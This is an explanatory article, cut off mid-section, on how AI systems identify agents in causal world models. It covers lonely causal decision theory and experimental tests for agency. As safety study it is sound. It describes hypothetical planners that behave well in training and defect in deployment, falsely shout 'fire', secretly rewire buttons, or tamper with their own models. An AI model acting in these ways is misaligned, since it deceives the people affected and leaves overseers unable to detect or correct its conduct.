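# How a system identifies agents in its world model

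## What identifying an agent in a world model means

Many AI systems choose what to do by predicting the results of each available action. They make these predictions with a world model, an internal representation of how their surroundings behave. Those surroundings usually include people, and often animals, companies and other machines, as well as things like furniture and weather. Some proposals for making AI systems safe or helpful work only if the system can tell which parts of its world model represent agents, which are roughly things that choose their actions in pursuit of a goal. Identifying an agent in a world model means putting a label, called an agent tag, on the variables that represent the agent or its decisions.

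Identifying agents in a world model is hard because the model can predict well without labeling them. For example, a robot might stand in front of a closed door with a person nearby. The robot can push the door, ask the person to open it, or wait.

### The door as a causal graph

Researchers use the term "world model" for quite different things, from video generators to learned simulators. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) broadly defines it as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment, such as its structure or dynamics, that helps with prediction or decisions. A world model useful for planning takes the current state *s* and a candidate action *a* and returns the probability of each next state *s′*, written p(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The robot can run such a model once each for pushing, asking and waiting, and compare the results.

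A causal graph represents the same knowledge in a diagram of variables. An arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B directly. The graph for the door needs four variables.

| Variable | What it stands for | Possible values | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | the robot's action | push, ask, wait | none |
| H | the person's choice | open the door, leave it | from R |
| D | the door | open, closed | from R and H |
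| U | how well things went for the robot | higher if the door is open | from D |

The robot's action can affect the door by two routes. Pushing goes directly from R to D, and asking goes from R through H to D.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. Wedging the door open is an intervention on D, which is different from seeing it open. A passer-by who finds the door open has some evidence that the person opened it, but whoever wedged it has none, because the wedge overrides the door's usual causes and leaves R and H as they were. Interventions also reveal arrows. To test for an arrow from A to B, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, describe changing A while holding every other variable fixed, and checking whether B responds. For example, we can test for the arrow from R to H by having the robot ask on some occasions and wait on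 others, and seeing whether the person behaves differently.

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions. In Zhu's formal version, it maps the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability for each possible action. "Push light doors, ask about heavy ones" is a policy, and so is the person's habit of opening doors for anyone who asks. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much an agent wants it. U is the robot's utility function. The person presumably has one too, and may want the door shut to keep the heat in, but this graph doesn't include it.

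A decision node is a variable whose value an agent chooses. Causal influence diagrams, the usual way to draw such problems, show decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds and the remaining "chance" variables as circles. R is a square, U is a diamond and D is a circle. H could be a square or a circle, and the robot's predictions are the same in both cases as long as the person's habits stay fixed.

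### Where the label could come from

The door's state is some function of the robot's action, the person's choice and chance, D = f(R, H, noise). The person's choice is some function of the robot's action and chance, H = g(R, noise). These equations have the same form, so for prediction, a heavy door that sometimes sticks and a tired person who sometimes refuses both respond to the robot with a certain probability. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a formalism that makes the difference between them exact. A structural causal model gives every variable an equation of this kind. A causal game, the version with agents in it, gives no equation for the decision variables, because a decision-maker is free to choose the rule, so someone has to specify which variables are decisions.

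Training a system to predict does not obviously settle whether it identifies agents, and its world model may not exist as a separate part with named variables. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's policy. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to the conditions in its title. A capable robot therefore probably has a world model somewhere, whatever its architecture. But the theorems concern how the environment behaves, and do not show that the model distinguishes agents from things.

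Physics does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a real agent with someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the boundary between player and game is clear. An agent in the physical world is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings and has no well-defined input and output channels. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) argues that agency depends on how we describe a system. A gas heats up when compressed, whether a human pushes a piston or wind drives air down a mountainside. Either the human or the wind counts as the "agent" because the description of the gas leaves out what made them act. Rovelli calls a computer that controls a door an "internal" agent because we could reconstruct its workings, and a man deciding whether to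 open a door an "independent" agent because his workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. Taken literally, this distinction is awkward for a planner, because the man would stop being an independent agent as the planner's model of him improved.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system, all of which can be applied to a thermostat. Taking the physical stance means using the laws of physics to work out how the metal strip inside bends as it cools, closes a contact and sends current to the boiler. Taking the design stance means ignoring the metal and assuming that the device works as designed, so if the dial points to 20 degrees, the boiler will stop at 20 degrees. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thermostat as a rational agent, ascribing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. On this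 view, the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, so it will turn on the boiler. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that all there is to having beliefs is being a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance.

Dennett himself raised the objection that this looks far too generous. The lectern in his lecture room behaved just as a rational lectern would if it wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world. He replied that describing it this way adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew the lectern would do nothing. He also argued that better physics would not make agents vanish. Martians who could compute every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from the particles up would still miss a real pattern unless they saw that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order. On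 Dennett's view, observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it then works is an objective fact. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* similarly suggests that talk of wants is worth having when it unifies a range of behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different cues, meets this condition, while a thermostat that always works through the same strip of metal seems a poor candidate.

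Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that any such test can work without an observer's choices. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that applying each of these four conditions requires a choice that the system does not determine. This is clearest for goals, since one can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as aiming to do so, and a rock as aiming to roll downhill. Ruling these out takes a further principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness, and the choice of principle is part of what they call a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. They also disagree with Dennett less than it first appears. Once somebody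 has chosen the variables and the standard of prediction, whether treating H as a chooser is useful can be a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues add that somebody has to make those choices, and a robot that learned its variables to predict doors and people may not have learned ones that suit the purpose of its tags.

### Presence, extent and influence

"Is that an agent?" runs together three questions that a planner has to answer separately.

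One question is whether an agent is present at all. A day's observation may not settle this, since a person whose arms are full leaves a door shut, just as a coat stand does. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the general point that outside constraints can keep an agent from acting, so an assessment has to consider what the system could do under other conditions. The paper treats the thermostat as the reverse case, because it keeps the room at the right temperature but merely reacts, with no internal process for weighing alternatives. This part of the argument relies on intuition about what most people would want to call an agent, and someone who accepts Dennett's criterion need not agree.

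Another question is which variables belong to the agent. The graph gives the person a single node, but a more detailed model would include the ear that hears the request, the activity in the brain, the hand, and the handle under the hand. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. One can reasonably count the stick as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on the activity. Researchers often avoid the question by fixing the answer beforehand. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) used a predefined set of nodes as the agent in its experiments on small simulated creatures, and concedes that a more fundamental account would need a way to find that set within a larger network. The question also applies to the system itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if two identical robots run the same program, one of them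 may conclude that it controls both robots' actions or only its own, depending on where it draws the line around "itself".

The remaining question is whether the system's own action can influence the agent. In the door graph, this influence is the arrow from R to H, and finding it requires intervening on R but no concept of agency. Whether the system can influence something is independent of whether that thing is tagged as an agent. A motor that opens the door when its sensor detects movement responds to the robot, though on most views it is not an agent. A caretaker who locked the door last night is an agent, but the robot can't change that decision today.

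### Three ways to get it wrong

A missed agent is one that the world model leaves untagged. If H has no tag, the robot does not distinguish a plan that works through the person from one that works through a lever. This can happen even when the model of the person is excellent. For example, a model that replaces H with a chain of variables for the eardrum, nerves and muscles may predict the person better but contain no single variable that looks like a chooser.

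Over-attribution is the opposite error, tagging something as an agent when it is not one. People are prone to this error too. Its consequences depend on how the system uses the tag. If the robot must not act through agents, tagging the door as an agent prevents the robot from pushing it, so the robot can't get through. If the robot is supposed to help agents get what they want, it will treat a door with a strong spring as wanting to be shut.

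In a boundary error, the model finds a real agent, but the tag covers the wrong variables. The tag may include the handle along with the hand, leave out the part of the person that the robot's request affects, or treat two agents as one. The choice of variables can cause this error even if the later reasoning is correct. Kenton and colleagues say that if a graph omits a real decision but includes variables it directly affects, their procedure for finding agents labels those variables as decisions. If H were deleted from the door graph, the procedure would label the door as a decision. That would be both an over-attribution and a missed agent, so the three errors can overlap.

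### Who needs agent tags

Designers who do not want a system to manipulate people need tags or an equivalent. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes training a system to maximise only those effects of its actions that do not pass through "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's preferences. In the door graph, with H marked as delicate, the robot would get credit for opening the door directly but not for any effect that came through the person. The aim is to give the system no systematic incentive to influence people's preferences, rather than to make it keep those preferences fixed. Lonely causal decision theory, the planning rule in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, instead has the system plan as if its action could not influence any agent's decision. Both approaches take the marks on the graph as given, so neither protects the person if H is not marked.

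A system meant to serve a particular person must identify that person and correctly separate them from everything else. A common formal model is the assistance game, in which a human acts on preferences that a robot cannot observe. The robot has the same utility as the human and has to learn those preferences from what the human does, so it must know which events are the human's decisions. If it also counts its own decisions, or the behaviour of the door spring, as the human's, it learns from the wrong evidence. Kenton and colleagues report that their procedure fails on the assistance game, assigning all the decisions to a single agent because the human and robot share one utility.

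The third group is researchers who draw decision diagrams of AI systems to check the systems for dangerous incentives, ideally before anyone trains them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read from such a diagram which variables an agent may have an incentive to observe and which it may have an incentive to control. In the door example, H lies on a path from the robot's decision to its utility, so the robot may have an incentive to control the person's choice.

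However, the incentive check can lead to false conclusions if the diagram misidentifies the agents. Kenton and colleagues discuss a standard type of learning system in which an actor picks actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action would bring. The actor follows the critic's estimates, and training moves those estimates towards the actual reward. A seemingly reasonable diagram shows only the critic as an agent. An analyst who applies the incentive check to it will wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its environment or its reward. A diagram that shows both as agents is accurate, but the check works only for single agents, so the field would need a version for several. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent is also accurate, and an analyst who applies the check to it will find the incentive to control both the environment and the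 reward.

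## Lonely causal decision theory and its need for agent tags

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) to remove an AI system's incentive to deceive people. LCDT makes a system plan as if it could not influence agents. It does this by editing the system's causal graph wherever there is an agent tag, so a wrong tag directly changes what the system does.

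Shimi and Hubinger rule out plans that work by changing anybody's decision, a category that is broader than deception but easier to define. A planner that sees no way to change anybody's decision has no reason to mislead anyone, although it also has no reason to ask anyone for help. Shimi and Hubinger see two obstacles to forbidding only deception. Nobody has a definition of deception precise enough to catch every trick, and even with a good definition, people might not be able to spot deception by a system more capable than they are. For example, a painting system can probably find an obscure picture to copy more easily than its overseers can establish that a picture is a copy.

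They call this a form of myopia, or short-sightedness. The more familiar form limits how far into the future a system plans, but nobody knows how to set a limit that is long enough for the system to be useful and too short for it to deceive. LCDT instead limits how a plan can achieve its effects. The system can plan for effects years away, provided that they don't depend on its influencing an agent.

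### The rule step by step

LCDT modifies causal decision theory, the standard rule that a planner should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. It has four steps:

1. Take the causal graph of the situation, with a tag on every variable that is an agent's decision.
2. Find every path from the planner's own decision to any other decision node, and cut the last arrow on that path. The planner's own future decisions count as other decision nodes.
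3. Replace each cut node with its average behaviour over the planner's possible actions, weighted by a fixed prior, which is a set of probabilities that the planner assigns to its own actions in advance.
4. Calculate the expected utility of each action in the edited graph, and choose the best one.

In the door graph, step 2 removes the arrow from the robot's action R to the person's choice H. Step 3 then gives H the distribution P′(H) = Σ π(*r*) P(H | R = *r*), where the sum runs over the robot's actions and π is the prior over those actions. This distribution doesn't depend on which action the robot takes.

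The system makes these cuts only when it chooses an action. Otherwise it keeps the original graph, so it can still learn that people respond to requests. Koen Holtman, who compared LCDT with his own work on planning in deliberately altered models, describes this as having two models. The first represents the world as accurately as possible, and the second is an edited copy called a "planning world". The system finds the best action in the planning world, then takes that action in the real world.

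### Working through the door example

Suppose the robot can either push the door or ask the person to open it, and its utility is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't. Pushing works with probability 0.3. The person opens the door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.2 otherwise.

Under ordinary causal planning, asking succeeds with probability 0.9. If the robot pushes, the door stays closed only if the push fails and the person does nothing, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Pushing succeeds with probability 0.44, so the robot asks.

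Under LCDT with an even prior, the robot fixes the person's chance of opening the door at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Asking then appears to have a 0.55 chance of success, because the request changes nothing in the edited graph. Pushing appears to have a 1 − 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.685 chance, so the robot pushes. Its real chance of success is only 0.44, because the person has not heard a request.

No prior would make the robot choose asking in this example. If *h* is the fixed probability that the person opens the door, the chance of success is *h* if the robot asks and *h* + 0.3(1 − *h*) if it pushes, which is higher unless *h* is 1. But the prior can matter if pushing also scratches the paint, which lowers utility by 0.1. With an even prior, pushing adds 0.135 to the chance of success, so the robot still pushes. If the prior instead gives asking a probability of 0.9, then *h* is 0.83 and pushing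 adds only 0.051. The robot then asks because it expects the person to open the door anyway, even though it calculates that asking has no effect.

Shimi and Hubinger state that, in general, the prior can affect the choice only if the planner can influence some outcome by a route with no agent on it and an agent downstream of the planner also influences that outcome. They don't know how a system should compute its prior, but they argue that the answer makes no difference in their own test problems. Holtman adds that the definition doesn't specify whether the prior may take account of events before the decision.

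### The cost of each tagging error

LCDT gives no protection when the system fails to tag an agent. If the robot models the person as an untagged chain of ear, nerves and muscles, LCDT has no link to cut, so the robot calculates 0.9 for asking and asks. This request is harmless, but by the same calculation the robot would falsely shout "fire" if that would get the door open with probability 0.99. Shimi and Hubinger accept that all of LCDT's guarantees disappear when the tags are wrong, and give the example of a mechanical model of a human with no agent-like component.

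A tag that covers too little of a person protects them only partly. If it covers only the part that responds to speech, the robot can still plan to influence them with a gesture. If the tag covers too much, such as the door handle along with the person's hand, the robot treats the handle as something it can't affect, so it can't plan to turn it.

Over-attribution makes the planner ignore useful causes. Suppose the person has left and the door now has a motor and a sensor. The motor opens the door with probability 0.95 if the robot steps in front of the sensor, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, because someone else may walk past. Forcing the door by hand still works with probability 0.3. The table compares the robot's calculations under LCDT, using an even prior.

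| What the robot faces | Calculated chance if it pushes or forces the door | Calculated chance if it asks or steps forward | What it does | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, tagged | 0.685 | 0.55 | pushes | 0.44 |
| Person, untagged | 0.44 | 0.90 | asks | 0.90 |
| Motor, untagged | 0.37 | 0.95 | steps forward | 0.95 |
| Motor, tagged | 0.668 | 0.525 | forces the door | 0.37 |

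With the mistaken tag, the robot forces a door that would have opened for it, and this protects nobody. If it couldn't force the door, it would calculate the same chance of success for every action and have no reason to prefer any of them.

Over-attribution is probably the safer error for LCDT, but it can be dangerous too. The planner assumes that a tagged device will behave the same way regardless of what the planner does. Suppose the sensor also stops the door from closing on people, and the robot considers leaving a crate in front of the sensor. If the sensor has an agent tag, the robot will predict that it keeps working normally.

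### The benchmark problems

Shimi and Hubinger analysed a set of small decision problems on paper and did not build an LCDT system. They assumed that each problem came with its agent tags, so the results show what LCDT does with correct tags.

In the iterated imitation problem, the planner can earn a larger reward later by behaving badly now. In each early round, the planner knows what a human will do and earns 1 for doing the same. In the last round, the human copies the planner if the planner got every earlier round wrong, and otherwise acts at random. Matching the human in the last round earns a large prize. Suppose there are ten early rounds and the prize is 30. A planner that matches the human in all ten can expect 10 + 15 = 25, while one that deliberately gets them all wrong is sure of 30. An ordinary causal planner therefore gets them all wrong. LCDT cuts the arrows from the early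 rounds to the human's last choice, so the planner expects no benefit from deliberate errors and matches the human in every early round.

The deception problem represents a system that might behave well only until nobody is checking. The planner doesn't know whether it is in training, where an overseer sees its action, or in deployment, where none does. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Under ordinary causal planning, the system sometimes cooperates in the hope of reaching deployment. LCDT cuts the arrow from the planner's action to the overseer, so the planner is indifferent about what it does in training. Defecting is still better in deployment, and since the planner can't tell the two apart, it always defects. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because developers would see the bad behaviour in training and could correct it. But the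 result depends on the world model tagging the overseer as an agent. If the overseer is an automated check without a tag, the planner may again have a reason to cooperate until it reaches deployment.

LCDT does badly when approval comes from a human. In one version of the approval problem, a calculation compares the planner's action with the desired one, and the planner earns 1 if they match. No agent is involved between the action and the score, so LCDT chooses correctly. In the other version, a human sees the action and decides whether to approve it. LCDT cuts the arrow from the action to the human, so the planner is indifferent between all its actions, even if it knows exactly which one the human wants. Shimi and Hubinger concede that such a system can't even ask a person to open a door.

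Holtman extends this point to systems that choose actions to earn a reward over many steps. If a human in the environment gives the reward, every policy looks equally good in the planning world, and the system is useless for most jobs. If a sensor or program gives the reward, and the world model doesn't tag it as an agent, LCDT may work very well. The system would pursue the reward but lose much of its incentive to manipulate bystanders. Mistakenly tagging the reward program as an agent could therefore make an otherwise useful system indifferent to its task.

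### Tasks that don't require influencing anyone

Shimi and Hubinger respond to these limits by proposing to use LCDT for simulation. Their main example is HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. An LCDT system could aim to give the answer HCH would give, since it can change its own answer to match HCH's without changing anyone's decision. An ordinary causal planner that could modify itself would have an incentive to tamper with its internal model of HCH, for instance by making it always give the same easily predicted answer. An LCDT system would have no such incentive, because LCDT cuts the arrows from the self-modification decision to the simulated people.

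Joe Collman, a commenter, objected that a good simulation of HCH would probably contain agents, so an LCDT planner would misjudge how changes to one part of its simulation affect the rest. Hubinger agreed that this was a concern. He suggested that the planner would try to simulate agents by non-agentic means, which might be safer but might be impossible to do efficiently. Collman replied that if a simulation gives the same response as a person to every input, then judged by behaviour it is as much an agent as the person. This is a serious problem for any method that tags agents purely by behaviour, because this use of LCDT requires the method to tag the person but not an accurate simulation of the person.

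Forecasting is another task where influence on people is mostly unwelcome. In *Recursive forecasting* (2026), Arun proposes getting long-range forecasts from a system that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. Developers ask it to predict its own next forecast, and reward it when that forecast arrives. They repeat this until the real outcome is known. Like other forecasting schemes, this one could encourage self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, several AI companies might ask whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. If the system predicts that they won't, each company may speed up and make the prediction true.

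Arun mentions LCDT models as one possible solution, since they would not account for the effect of a forecast on other agents' behaviour. He says they have their own problems and would need some modification, but doesn't develop the idea. For LCDT to remove the incentive in the example, the forecaster's world model would have to tag the companies, or the people who run them, as agents. If it represented "industry speed" as a single untagged trend, the incentive would remain.

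### Objections that apply even with correct tags

The comments on the LCDT proposal raise several objections that better tags would not resolve. One is that a planner can leave a person's decision alone and change what the decision does. Suppose someone is about to press one of two buttons. The planner can predict which one they will press and swap the wires so that it has the effect the planner wants. LCDT doesn't prevent this, because it cuts the planner's link to the person but not to the wiring. At the door, the robot could predict that the person will press "lock" and rewire that button to open the door.

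Shimi first responded that this is bad behaviour but not deception. The planner doesn't expect its actions to change how people react, so it has no reason to hide the behaviour, and overseers could catch it in training. The commenter agreed that the planner wouldn't try to hide the rewiring, but pointed out that it has no reason to reveal it either. If developers correct every case they notice, the tricks that remain may be the ones they can't see. This seems right, and it limits the assurance LCDT can provide, because removing the incentive to hide something doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it.

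Collman argued that a planner that assumes it can't influence any agent can't consistently expect to influence anything. In his example, a person is flying a kite and an LCDT system considers burning it. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. Burning the kite removes the first two options, but LCDT has to keep the person's behaviour fixed. The system must therefore expect the burning to have no effect, or accept a contradictory model in which the kite is almost certainly gone and the person is probably still flying it. Almost any real action changes somebody's future options a little, so the problem would arise constantly.

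Hubinger accepted the contradiction. He argued that it exists only at the moment of choice and doesn't affect what the system learns, and that a system built to simulate HCH could still do so. Shimi granted that a system using LCDT can't draw sensible conclusions about actions that change a person's options, but denied that it needs to in order to be useful. Holtman thought "contradiction" was too strong, because a causal model always produces some score for an action, even if the predicted scene is as odd as the person going through the motions of flying an invisible kite. He worried that a bad enough planning world could lead to ineffective or even dangerous actions.

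So Collman's conclusion is too strong as a description of what an LCDT planner calculates, because the planner can still expect to burn the kite. But its predictions are unreliable whenever its actions affect what people can do, which is true of many of the actions people would most want it to avoid. Collman also pointed out that the planner would accept arbitrarily bad effects on agents for a tiny gain elsewhere, if those effects came about through the agents' decisions. Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to make bad behaviour show up in training, and that making the system behave well is a separate task.

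In another example from Collman, a system considers deleting itself to free up memory. If an arrow runs directly from deletion to available memory, deletion looks useful. If the arrow runs through the memory that its future self will use, and the graph treats that future self as an agent, LCDT cuts the path and deletion looks pointless. Both graphs describe the same facts. A correct list of agents is therefore not enough, because the planner's behaviour also depends on which other variables the model includes and how it connects them.

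Another difficulty is that LCDT treats the system's own future decisions as beyond its influence, so its plans depend on its prior about those decisions. The system might still start building a factory if its prior is that its future self will probably finish the job. It would not start if its prior is that it will do nothing after the current step. One commenter noted that the second prior prevents long-term plans but also stops the system from working through a problem in stages, while the first allows both. Shimi agreed and said he did not know where the prior should come from.

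### Belief or objective

A later reading of LCDT treats it as part of what the system wants rather than as a belief about the world. As a belief, LCDT is false, since actions do influence people, and a capable system might discover this and drop the rule. On the later reading, the robot wants the door open but does not want to get it open by influencing the person. Similarly, someone can want money but refuse to steal it without believing that theft never pays. Hubinger similarly wrote in the comments that the system should know that its actions influence agents and not care. He also argued that an LCDT system would have no reason to replace its own decision rule, because it would not expect the change to affect its later decisions.

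On this reading, LCDT resembles the path-specific objectives described earlier, which give a system credit only for effects that don't pass through certain parts of the world. This answers the objection that LCDT depends on a factual mistake. But the calculations are unchanged, so the robot still pushes the door and may still rewire the buttons, and LCDT still needs the same agent tags.

### Where the tags might come from

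Shimi and Hubinger suggest three sources of agent tags as early ideas, without working any of them out. The suggestions appear in a section of reflections that they were still trying to clarify.

The first is that agency may be a natural abstraction, a summary of part of the world that many different learners would converge on. A world model might then tag agents without explicit instruction. They think large language models are a plausible case, since these models have to reproduce many texts that use the idea of agency. However, a system that has a concept of agents may not apply it to every description of a person. One commenter imagined a system that treats an agent as beyond its influence, but then finds inputs to a "biological neural net" that produce the results it wants. Shimi replied that the model should detect when it is splitting an agent into parts, and still treat the whole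 as beyond its influence.

Designers could try to enforce this by forbidding influence through anything that counts as an agent at any level of detail. But each agent tag removes a way for the system to achieve its goals, so training that rewards success might favour world models that represent fewer things as agents.

The second idea is to replace causal graphs with finite factored sets, a mathematical framework that might help a system infer which variables there are and how they are related. Shimi and Hubinger had not looked into this in detail. Holtman's comments show why something like it may be necessary. In a learned model, a single node may represent a large part of the surroundings, including vases, conveyor belts and people. Tagging that node would prevent the planner from planning to move a vase, but leaving it untagged would leave the people unprotected, so something has to split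 the node before any tag can be correct.

The third idea is to train the system to imitate how people use Dennett's intentional stance. Shimi and Hubinger expected this to produce cautious tags, because people tend to treat too many things as agents. Tagging too many things would usually be the better error for LCDT, though the system might force open automatic doors that it had tagged as agents. But people make these judgements about things they can recognise, such as animals and machines. Those judgements give less guidance about a variable inside a learned model that corresponds to half a person, or to a person and a conveyor belt together.

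Holtman thought that LCDT could be useful even with imperfect tags, since it would still suppress some manipulation. It does remove the robot's reason to manipulate each agent that has a tag. But if a tagged caretaker and an untagged visitor are both standing near the door, the robot still has a reason to manipulate the visitor.

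## Testing for agents by changing what their actions do

LCDT protects only the people its world model tags as agents, so it needs a reliable way to assign the tags. One approach is to experiment. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would probably charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't fit, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

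The definition builds on Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons. If a mouse goes right because the cheese is there, it should stop going right once it knows the cheese has moved. An experimenter can check this without knowing in advance which parts of the system make decisions or what their goals are. The test depends on what the mouse would do in changed conditions, unlike methods that score observed behaviour by how well a goal compresses or predicts it.

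### The mouse on the ice

The main example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is D → X → U.

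Going right succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should go right.

Kenton and colleagues add mechanism variables to represent what an experimenter changes. Each one sets how another variable depends on its causes. The three ordinary variables, which they call object-level variables, each have a mechanism. The mechanism for X is the slip probability, the mechanism for U is the probability that the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule. A mechanised causal graph includes both kinds of variable, and it can have arrows from one mechanism to another.

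The table shows what happens when the experimenter changes the mechanisms and the mouse learns of the change.

| Probability of ending up on the chosen side | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
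| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

Moving most of the cheese to the left flips the mouse's rule, which reveals an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the rule. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side also flips the rule, which reveals an arrow from the slip mechanism. Making both changes at once leaves the mouse's best choice unchanged, so an experimenter who tried only that combination would miss both arrows. An experimenter can also miss an arrow by making only a small change, as the last row shows.

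The arrows between mechanisms run opposite to the order of events. The mouse chooses before it finds the cheese, but the location of the cheese shapes its rule for choosing. Kenton and colleagues connect this to Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

The experiment works only if the mouse can find out what has changed. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese for a single trial, which is an intervention on an object-level variable, the mouse will go right as usual whether or not it can adapt. The experimenter has to intervene on the mechanism by making the change in every trial, wait until the mouse has finished learning, and then observe its choices over many trials.

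### From experiments to a diagram of agents

Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms. One of them, *mechanised causal graph discovery*, builds a mechanised graph from experimental results. It tests every pair of variables, including the mechanisms, for an arrow in the same way as before, by changing one variable while holding the rest fixed. In the mouse example, it finds the arrows D → X → U, the arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and the two arrows into the mouse's rule.

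The same algorithm then works out which arrows point to something the agent wants for its own sake. The mouse responds to the ice and to the cheese, but it cares about its footing only as a way of getting cheese. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is called a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything downstream.
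- V's mechanism stops responding when V itself no longer affects anything downstream.

If the experimenter hands out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. The arrow from the slip mechanism therefore fails the first condition. The arrow from the cheese mechanism meets it, because nothing in the graph lies downstream of U. To check the second condition, the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. Changing the cheese probabilities no longer affects the mouse's rule, so the arrow from the cheese mechanism meets this condition too and is terminal. If the rule had still changed, something other than the results of the mouse's choice would have to explain it.

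The *agency identification* algorithm turns the mechanised graph into a decision diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism. The algorithm assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them. In the mouse graph, it labels D as a decision, U as a utility and X as neither.

*Mechanism identification* does the reverse, converting a decision diagram into a mechanised graph. For each decision, it uses a standard graphical criterion to find the mechanisms that a decision-maker might need to know to choose well, and draws an arrow from each of them to the decision rule. It marks an arrow as terminal if a path runs from the decision to one of the agent's utilities without passing through another. A researcher who has drawn a diagram by intuition can use this algorithm to see which experimental results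 to expect if the diagram is correct.

### What the theorems assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that discovering the mechanised graph and then identifying agency recovers the correct decision diagram. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision that can affect one of its utilities. All of its decisions and utilities connect to each other in this way, and none of them connect to another agent's.
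2. Every agent responds optimally to every change in a mechanism, taking account of what the other agents do.
3. An agent that finds several rules equally good always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal edges enter.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

They also prove that agency identification undoes mechanism identification, and that the reverse holds provided every mechanism that receives an arrow from another mechanism also receives a terminal edge. Otherwise the mechanised graph contains information that the decision diagram cannot represent.

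Under Assumption 4, only decisions adapt to their own downstream effects. This is close to the definition of an agent. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments will find the agents if a system consists of agents in this sense, but it doesn't show that the definition picks out the right things.

Without the full set of assumptions, the method can still find a decision if the graph includes something the agent wants or a step towards it, the experimenter can change that variable's mechanism enough to alter the agent's best policy, and the agent can respond to the change. However, without those assumptions, the method may also mislabel other variables as decisions. It may also miss people who act from habit. For example, someone who always holds the door for strangers might keep doing so for a while after it stopped helping anyone.

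When assumption 1 fails, the method can miss an agent. Suppose a hotel guest writes a review after leaving, when it can affect the hotel but not the guest's stay. The guest may still benefit from being known for writing honest reviews, because the hotel will then look after them. Kenton and colleagues analyse a game like this, in which one agent's choice affects only the other agent's utility. Their procedure labels the choice and the choosing agent's own utility as ordinary chance variables. They leave open how to extend the method to agents that use their reputation.

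### Mistakes in earlier diagrams

Kenton and colleagues apply their method to several published or proposed diagrams, including some by members of their own group. One concerns a content recommendation system, which might push users towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. In 2021, Everitt and others suggested rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Their diagram has no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

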